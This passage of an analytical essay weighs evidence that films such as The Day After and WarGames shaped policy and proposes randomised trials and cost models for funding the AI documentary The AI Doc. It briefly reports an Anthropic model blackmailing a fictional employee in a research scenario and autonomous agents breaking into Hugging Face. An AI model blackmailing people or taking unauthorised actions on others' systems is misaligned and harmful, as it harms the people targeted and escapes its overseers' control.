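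If the film helped to cause a reversal, someone close to Reagan might have recorded him mentioning it while discussing the January speech or contacts with Moscow. Reagan came close to this in his diary on 18 November, when he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them. He and Shultz had been discussing a small group of experts who could help to open new channels to Moscow. But the entry mentions the film only as propaganda, and nothing connects it with the plan for new channels.

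### Doubts about Able Archer

Able Archer 83 was a NATO rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. According to a well-known account, Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first. If Reagan learned of this in November 1983, it could explain his softer tone better than *The Day After* could.

Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders did not fear a nuclear attack during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. He traces most of the story to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. East German and Czechoslovak files treat the exercise as routine. Soviet-bloc forces did raise their alert level, but they ended the alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulating the use of nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Politburo met the following week, it discussed only domestic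 matters. Leaders who had just feared a nuclear attack would hardly have behaved this way, though Miles cannot rule out every version of the story because the KGB's own archives remain largely closed.

The National Security Archive (2013) takes the scare more seriously. It published a May 1984 CIA estimate reporting that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened readiness. But in the same estimate, the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe they faced an imminent conflict with the United States.

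Fischer's thesis depends more on what Reagan believed than on what the Soviets believed. McFarlane recalled 26 years later, in 2009, that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. Reagan's diary for 18 November mentions Soviet paranoia but not the exercise. In June 1984 he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", which suggests he was still working out the idea five months after his January speech.

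Doubts about Able Archer do little to strengthen the case that the film influenced Reagan. They weaken one rival explanation for a sudden change in his thinking, but they also weaken the claim that his thinking changed suddenly, which rests partly on the account of a president shaken by coming close to war.

### The treaty and the telegram

The film did not give Reagan the idea of eliminating the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty. The United States had proposed removing them from Europe two years before he saw the film, and the Soviets had refused. The treaty became possible only when the Soviet position changed under Gorbachev. The film could still have helped by making Reagan more willing to meet Soviet leaders or to trust an agreement with them.

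The film might also have influenced the Soviet side. Miles notes that the East German leader Erich Honecker mentioned it to visiting members of the US Congress in 1986, while discussing the importance of arms control. Soviet television showed it in 1987, the year of the treaty. These events show that communist governments knew about the film and found it useful, but not that it changed what they were willing to sign. Gorbachev was already negotiating when Soviet viewers saw it.

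Reagan supposedly sent a telegram to the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, after a summit with Gorbachev. In the usual version, Reagan told Meyer that his film had played a part in the agreement. If real, the telegram would be the most striking evidence for the film's role, and the kind of smoking-gun evidence that is rare in process tracing. The *Lawrence Journal-World*, the local newspaper in the film's main location, carried the story in 2003.

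But Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth, and that the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written to him. His denial is convincing because he had good reason to want the story to be true. The friend's belief that the film had mattered is no better as evidence than anyone else's. The film may still have influenced policy, but the evidence for that is the diary and the order of events.

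Documents from the time confirm that *The Day After* depressed Reagan and led his staff to plan a public response. The film may have added to his wish to talk to the Soviets, but he already had other reasons, and no known document from the time links the film to that wish. There is little evidence that the January speech depended on the film, and even less that the treaty did.

### *WarGames* and computer security

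The influence of another film Reagan saw that year, *WarGames*, is easier to trace. A teenager in the film breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, he described the plot a few days later to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

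More studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications. Here the film prompted a question, which led to an inquiry and then to a directive on the same subject. Equivalent evidence for *The Day After* would be a record of Reagan asking his advisers after the film whether to change their approach to Moscow, and of a subsequent review that recommended the January speech.

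It is still uncertain whether the directive would have been issued without the film. Specialists had warned about the security of shared computers since the 1960s, and the National Security Agency had its own reasons to want a larger role in protecting them. In the summer of 1983, the authorities caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress held hearings on the subject that autumn. The directive came 15 months after the film, so any of these could have led to a similar policy. The evidence for the film's influence also depends partly on people's memories of a meeting.

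*WarGames* could probably influence policy more easily than *The Day After*. Reagan had been thinking about the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons for decades, but he seems to have given little thought to computer security, so a film could raise a question he had not already answered. Computer security also had no mass movement on either side, and Reagan could act by signing a directive, without persuading Congress or Moscow. Critics of the directive objected to giving a military intelligence agency so much power over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that moved much of that responsibility to a civilian agency.

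## Using this evidence to fund films about AI

Campaigners worried about AI hope a film can do for their cause what they believe *The Day After* did for nuclear arms control. Their main candidate so far is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in American cinemas in March 2026 and reached Netflix in September. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and asks more than 40 people what AI will do to the world his child grows up in. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies.

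### What the film's backers hope for

The producers of *The AI Doc* took up the subject after hearing from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology. Both appear in the film. In the center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Raskin says the pair have argued for years that "we need a Day After for AI". Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would be like *An Inconvenient Truth* or *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media.

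The history behind these comparisons is less encouraging than Harris and Raskin suggest. Raskin quotes Reagan's diary as calling for "all we can" to prevent a nuclear war, but omits the words about having a deterrent. Harris says *The Day After* crystallised a mass movement, but most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze the year before it aired. The best study of how *An Inconvenient Truth* affected behaviour found only a small, short-lived rise in carbon offsets.

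The producers describe more modest aims. Daniel Kwan points out that nuclear war has one obvious worst case to put on screen, whereas AI could affect so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". He hopes viewers will leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". A survey could test whether viewers believe this, but they could believe it without supporting any particular law. One viewer might reject the default path because she wants AI companies to slow down, and another because he wants his own country to build AI faster than China.

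The campaign around the film is more specific. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, a policy report and a movement to join. It also lists seven principles, including that AI companies owe the public a duty of care and that countries should agree on limits. When the film reached Netflix, the Center used *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) to ask supporters to share the film with five people and host screenings, in order to create "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives".

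Other groups have aimed more directly at Washington. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of THE AI DOC* invited guests to an opening-night showing in Georgetown, with a question session led by campaigners. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) argued that the film shows why Congress can't stay passive. Campaigners find the film useful for making their case, but a funder can't tell from this whether it has changed any legislator's mind.

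*The AI Doc* took about $1.3 million at the box office, which suggests roughly 100,000 tickets. Netflix could bring it a much larger audience, though probably not an enormous one. In the week *The AI Doc* arrived there, the service's most popular English-language film, a Tyler Perry comedy-drama, had 9.7 million views (Netflix, 2026).

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the film's effect on its viewers. Raskin describes people crying, laughing and gasping at the Sundance festival, and Kwan says test audiences were glad to have watched it with other people. These reactions suggest that the film is moving, but not that it changes views on policy.

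### Objections from opposite directions

In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, published by Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the film gives too much authority to people who predict human extinction and doesn't mention their more extreme proposals. She also disputes its placement of Harris between the optimists and the pessimists. The Future of Life Institute gave his organisation $500,000, partly to help groups worried about extinction coordinate their messages.

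Weiss-Blatt disputes three claims that interviewees make in the film. The first is that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. She replies that researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Both accounts could be partly right, since researchers can build a situation that makes blackmail likely without telling the model to do it. The second claim is that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, but consumer, competition and civil rights laws already apply to AI. The third is that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt notes that data centres in one dry Arizona county used 905 million gallons in a year, compared with 29 billion for golf courses.

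Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, object to the film for a different reason. Emily Bender, a linguist, appears in the film because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. She and Muldowney say he instead accepts both the predictions of disaster and the promises of miracles, and that both exaggerate what the technology can do. They prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, another 2026 documentary, about AI's environmental damage, its treatment of workers and its historical links with eugenics.

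None of these critics measured what viewers came to believe, but their objections show why a funder has to decide what counts as success. If *The AI Doc* leads people to care more about extinction and less about working conditions, Harris might see that as a success, but Bender would not.

### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more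 to worry about.

Newspapers and websites made this sound much more important. Drezner's *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* collects headlines such as AV Club's, which said Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film. None of those stories added any information about the order to the original report. Drezner calls the film's role "modest at best".

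The original report supports his view. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet had discussed it at two more. Biden had also questioned technology executives and campaigners, and the White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

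Reed's remark is good evidence that the president saw the film and that it fitted his existing concerns, but it falls short of the evidence about *WarGames*. Nobody has described a question Biden asked because of *Mission: Impossible*, or a clause that officials added because of it. The order's guidance on labelling AI-generated content has more to do with fake pictures and voices than with the film's sinking submarine. The requirement to share safety tests fits the plot better, but months of meetings could easily have produced it without the film.

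A film that affects policy by influencing one leader can also lose its effect when that leader leaves office. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### A survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The event wasn't a film screening, but screening organisers could run the same kind of survey, and its results would be just as easy to misread.

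The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the book with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

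About 180 people attended, so half of the audience is missing from the result. If nobody in that half changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points. There was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure.

The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was in the 40% to 60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. And 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

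Even the size of the rise is less exact than it looks, because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%.

Newcomers to the subject seemed easier to persuade, but this may only reflect when the survey asked about prior knowledge. People who said they had known a little raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who said they had known a great deal raised theirs by only 3. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people whom the talk surprised might have decided that they must have known very little. That would create the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

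The study is still some evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of people who came to hear it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of its limits. The study provides almost no evidence about how a documentary affects people browsing Netflix, or about what anyone in the audience believed a month later.

### Other reasons for opinion to change

An AI bill filed in the week *The AI Doc* reached Netflix would be even weaker evidence than the Harvard survey. Legislators file so many AI bills that some will coincide with any film's release, and a bill usually takes more than a few days to draft. The bill would be useful evidence only if its sponsor had seen the film earlier, changed the draft afterwards and left some record of why.

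Changes in public opinion are just as hard to attribute to the film. In July 2026, between its two releases, autonomous agents that OpenAI researchers had created broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took about 17,000 actions on its systems. Pozirekides's *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (2026) describes Netflix's own documentary about the attack, *AI Gone Wild*, which Netflix released four weeks after *The AI Doc* arrived. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) mentions several other incidents since the spring and growing warnings from inside the industry. Weitzman (2026) reviewed another documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, at the Tribeca festival in June.

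If a pollster found more support for regulation in October than in March, any of these could be the reason. Comparing viewers with non-viewers may not help, because people who choose to watch a film about AI probably also follow AI news more closely.

Public opinion may also have little room to move. In the 2023 poll, taken before most of these events, 70% of voters already called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The poll asked about priority, not any particular law, but Kwan too believes that people on the left and right already want something done. If he is right, a film about AI, like one about the nuclear freeze in 1983, might achieve more by making supporters care more about the issue than by persuading everyone else.

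### How many people a film might persuade, and at what cost

Suppose 10 million American adults watch a film about AI, and it raises their support for some regulation by 2 percentage points. That adds 200,000 supporters, which raises support among all 260 million American adults by about 0.08 percentage points.

No ordinary poll could detect that. If support is near 50%, the number of people needed in each of two polls, one before the film and one after, is about:

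n = 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² / d²

Here d is the change in support, written as a fraction (0.00077), and 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the 5% level. Each poll would need about 6.6 million people.

If the film costs $5 million, each new supporter costs $25. Political adverts can look much cheaper. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) tested adverts for Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* estimates that the heaviest advertising would cost about $3 million a week across the state and shift opinion by about 5 points. In an electorate of 14 million, that is 700,000 people at less than $5 each.

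But the effect of the adverts disappeared within a week of their ending. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* describes other field experiments on campaigns in which effects on vote choice were either very small or very short-lived. If a quarter of the film's new supporters still held their view a year later, they would cost $100 each, or about $2 per week of support, making the film better value than the adverts. If its effect also disappeared within a week, the film would be several times worse value. The comparison is rough because choosing between candidates is different from supporting a policy.

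Funders of online videos may compare cost per minute watched instead, because platforms report minutes watched, but this doesn't measure persuasion. A $5 million film that 10 million people watch for 104 minutes costs about half a cent per minute watched, as does a $10,000 video that 200,000 people watch for ten minutes. A minute of the film may persuade more or less than a minute of the video, and people who click on a video about AI may already agree with it. In the experiment with social media creators, an hour or so of short videos shifted political views slightly, but the researchers had to pay people to watch closely.

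### From supporters to laws

A funder who wants a law has to guess at several more steps. Let P be the chance that the film is the reason a law passes:

P = (V × L × F / N) × k + d

V is the number of viewers, L the rise in support among them, F the share of that rise that lasts, and N the adult population. Each extra percentage point of lasting public support raises the chance of a law by k percentage points. This time d is the chance that the film brings about the law in some other way, such as by impressing a president or making the issue more salient.

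If a quarter of the rise lasts, k is 1 and d is 0.1%, new supporters raise the chance of a law by about 0.02%, or one in 5,200. Adding d brings the total to about 0.12%, or one in 840.

The law might also be a bad one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it helps, a 30% chance that it does equal harm and a 10% chance that it makes no difference. The expected benefit is then only 0.3 times what it would be if the law were sure to help. For a $5 million film to pay for itself, a helpful law would have to be worth about $14 billion to society. The table changes one guess at a time:

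| Input | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic | Value a law would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the film | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million | $56 billion to $6 billion |
| Viewers | 1 million | 10 million | 30 million | $16 billion to $11 billion |
| Rise in support among viewers | 0.5 points | 2 points | 6 points | $16 billion to $11 billion |
| Share of the rise that lasts | 0% | 25% | 75% | $17 billion to $11 billion |
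| Effect of one point of support on the chance of a law | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points | $16 billion to $8 billion |
| Chance of causing a law in another way | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | $87 billion to $1.6 billion |
| Chance that the law helps / harms | 50% / 40% | 60% / 30% | 80% / 10% | $42 billion to $6 billion |

Surveys and experiments can measure the number of viewers, the rise in support and how long it lasts, but these inputs change the required value least. The chance of influencing policy in some other way (d) changes it more than fiftyfold, and nobody has measured that chance. The measurable inputs matter less partly because the central guesses make d five times as important as the new supporters. If d were zero, tripling the audience would cut the required value to a third. The inputs are also related, since a film with 30 million viewers is more likely to reach a president or worry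 a senator.

If a film is as likely to lead to a harmful law as a helpful one, funding it is not justified, however large the effects of those laws would be. If a harmful law is more likely, the film does damage on average, even if it costs nothing.

A film about AI could well do harm. Just as Reagan's alarm about nuclear war led him to speed up missile defence, a president frightened by a film about AI might try to win the race to build it. Weiss-Blatt ends her review by warning that China is pressing ahead while Western film-makers give airtime to people who want to stop AI. A film could also lead companies to lobby harder, or turn one party against regulation, as *Don't Look Up* may have turned Republican viewers against climate policy.

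People will also disagree about whether $14 billion is a lot, and a better estimate of L will not settle that disagreement. That sum is very little to someone who thinks a good law would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction, but someone who thinks that risk is imaginary will expect most such laws to do harm.

### Funding a film despite the uncertainty

Funding films about AI may be worthwhile even if most of them achieve nothing, because one might achieve a great deal. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* very likely brought a law forward, and *WarGames* seems to have prompted a review of computer security. If a good AI law is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a small chance of a similar success could justify spending $5 million. A few failures wouldn't show that the funder was wrong. If each film has a 1% chance of success, a funder who backs 20 of them has an 82% chance of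 seeing none succeed.

Leaders may also be easier to influence on AI than they were on nuclear weapons, because many are probably still forming their views. Politicians may overrate the influence of films on voters, too. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* points out that politicians do not appear to believe the experiments showing how little adverts achieve. A legislator who thinks a film has stirred up the public may act even if it has not.

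This argument can justify almost any film. Nobody can check whether the chance of influencing a leader is 1% or 0.01%, so an enthusiastic funder can choose whichever number supports the grant. The famous successes are a poor guide, because few people remember the films that weren't followed by a law. If the goal is to influence a few hundred legislators, a film for 10 million people is an expensive way to reach them. The same money could pay several experts to brief them for years.

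The grant also has to change what people can watch. Several documentaries about AI came out in 2026, and Netflix released *AI Gone Wild* about three months after the attack it describes. *The AI Doc* took two and a half years to make, although its producers had hoped to finish it in about nine months. If a funder starts a similar film now, studios may already have covered the subject, or a studio might have paid for the film anyway.

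Small grants to films that already have a distributor look easier to justify than paying for a whole production. The distributor covers most of the cost of reaching the public. The funder can then pay for screenings for legislators, and for fact-checking and audience tests while the makers can still change the film. These cost far less than $5 million and bear on the most important guesses in the table.

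### Randomising the promotion

The Texas trial is a good model for testing a film's release. In January 2006, Perry's campaign let researchers decide when his television adverts would start, and how many would run, in 18 of the state's 20 media markets. The researchers grouped similar markets, then randomly assigned them start dates and numbers of adverts. Interviewers telephoned voters every day without mentioning the adverts, and called them again five weeks later, just before the primary election.

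The television adverts improved Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 points in the weeks they ran, according to J-PAL. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, which is close to zero. The radio adverts had no significant effect. A single poll would have made the television adverts look very effective or useless depending on whether it was taken during the campaign or on the eve of the vote, so the timing of the surveys matters as much as the randomisation.

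A distributor can randomise the promotion of a Netflix film, even though the film itself is available nationwide. It could pair up the 200 or so American media markets so that each pair has similar politics and similar interest in AI, then toss a coin to decide which market in each pair gets local adverts, screenings and visits from the director first. The other would get them two months later. News of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would reach both groups at the same time, so it would not by itself create a difference between them.

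This design measures the effect of the whole promotion. The adverts themselves carry a message about AI, so the promotion is not a valid instrument for the effect of watching the film. The design also misses the effect of national news coverage, which reaches both groups.

Opinion polls would be of little use here. If the promotion raises the share of adults who watch from 4% to 8%, a 2-point effect on those extra viewers again becomes 0.08 points in the population. The researchers should instead count actions with complete records, such as letters to legislators or petition signatures with postcodes. Sign-ups through the QR code at the end of the film would be a poor choice because almost nobody can scan it without watching, so sign-ups would rise with the audience even if the film changed no minds.

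### Testing the film on individuals

A separate experiment could measure the viewing effect by paying some people to watch *The AI Doc* at home and others to watch a documentary on an unrelated subject. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second watched *The AI Doc*, a 2-point viewing effect would appear as a 1.1-point difference between the groups. Detecting that difference would take about 32,000 people in each group, or about 16,000 if their earlier answers explained half of the variation in their later ones. Film-makers who hoped for a 6-point effect could test for it with a ninth as many people.

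The surveys should take place a day, three months and a year after people watch the film. Running the first survey on a rough cut would give the filmmakers time to fix a scene that confuses people or puts them off.

### Randomising screenings for legislators

The direct route needs its own trial. Campaigners usually invite people who are likely to be sympathetic, show the film and hold a discussion with advocates, as they did at the Georgetown screening. If a guest later supported a bill, nobody could tell whether the reason was the film, the discussion or views the guest already held.

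A better plan would randomly assign state legislators' offices to three groups. The first would be invited to a screening, the second would be invited to a briefing of the same length without the film, and the third would get nothing until the trial was over. Comparing the first two would show whether the film has more effect than an hour or two with an expert. Researchers would count public actions, such as sponsoring a bill or asking about AI at a hearing, and compare all the offices in each group, including those that declined.

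With 400 offices in each group, and 10% of offices sponsoring an AI bill anyway, the trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the invitation raised that share to about 17%. If half of the invited offices came, the film would have to lead about one in seven of them to sponsor a bill they otherwise would not have. Splitting all of the more than 7,000 state legislators into two groups would lower the detectable rise to about 2 percentage points. Even that trial could not measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a law, but it could show whether the film leads more legislators to sponsor a bill, which is the first step towards a law.

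Legislators talk to each other, and party leaders often decide how they vote. If an aide who saw the film persuades a colleague in the comparison group, the trial will understate the film's effect. Assigning whole committees or legislatures would reduce this problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Before any of these trials starts, the researchers should publish the questions they will ask, the bills they will count and the dates they will stop. The seven principles from the film's campaign would make poor survey questions as written, because few people will object to building AI "safely and transparently". A question that involves a trade-off would be more informative, such as whether the government should be able to block a model that fails a safety test even if this delays new medicines.

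The list should include results the funder would not like. Researchers could ask whether viewers feel nothing can be done, whether they now want their country to build AI faster, and whether the gap between the parties has widened. They could also ask about the claims Weiss-Blatt disputes, to see whether viewers leave with the wrong idea of how much law applies to AI. Inviting critics such as Weiss-Blatt and Bender to write some of the questions would make a favourable result harder to dismiss.

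Somebody with no stake in the film should run the surveys and publish the results whatever they are. The funder should write down beforehand what results would make it stop funding films. For example, it might refuse to pay for a sequel if the film raised support by less than a percentage point after three months and the offices that attended screenings did no more about AI than offices that got a briefing instead.
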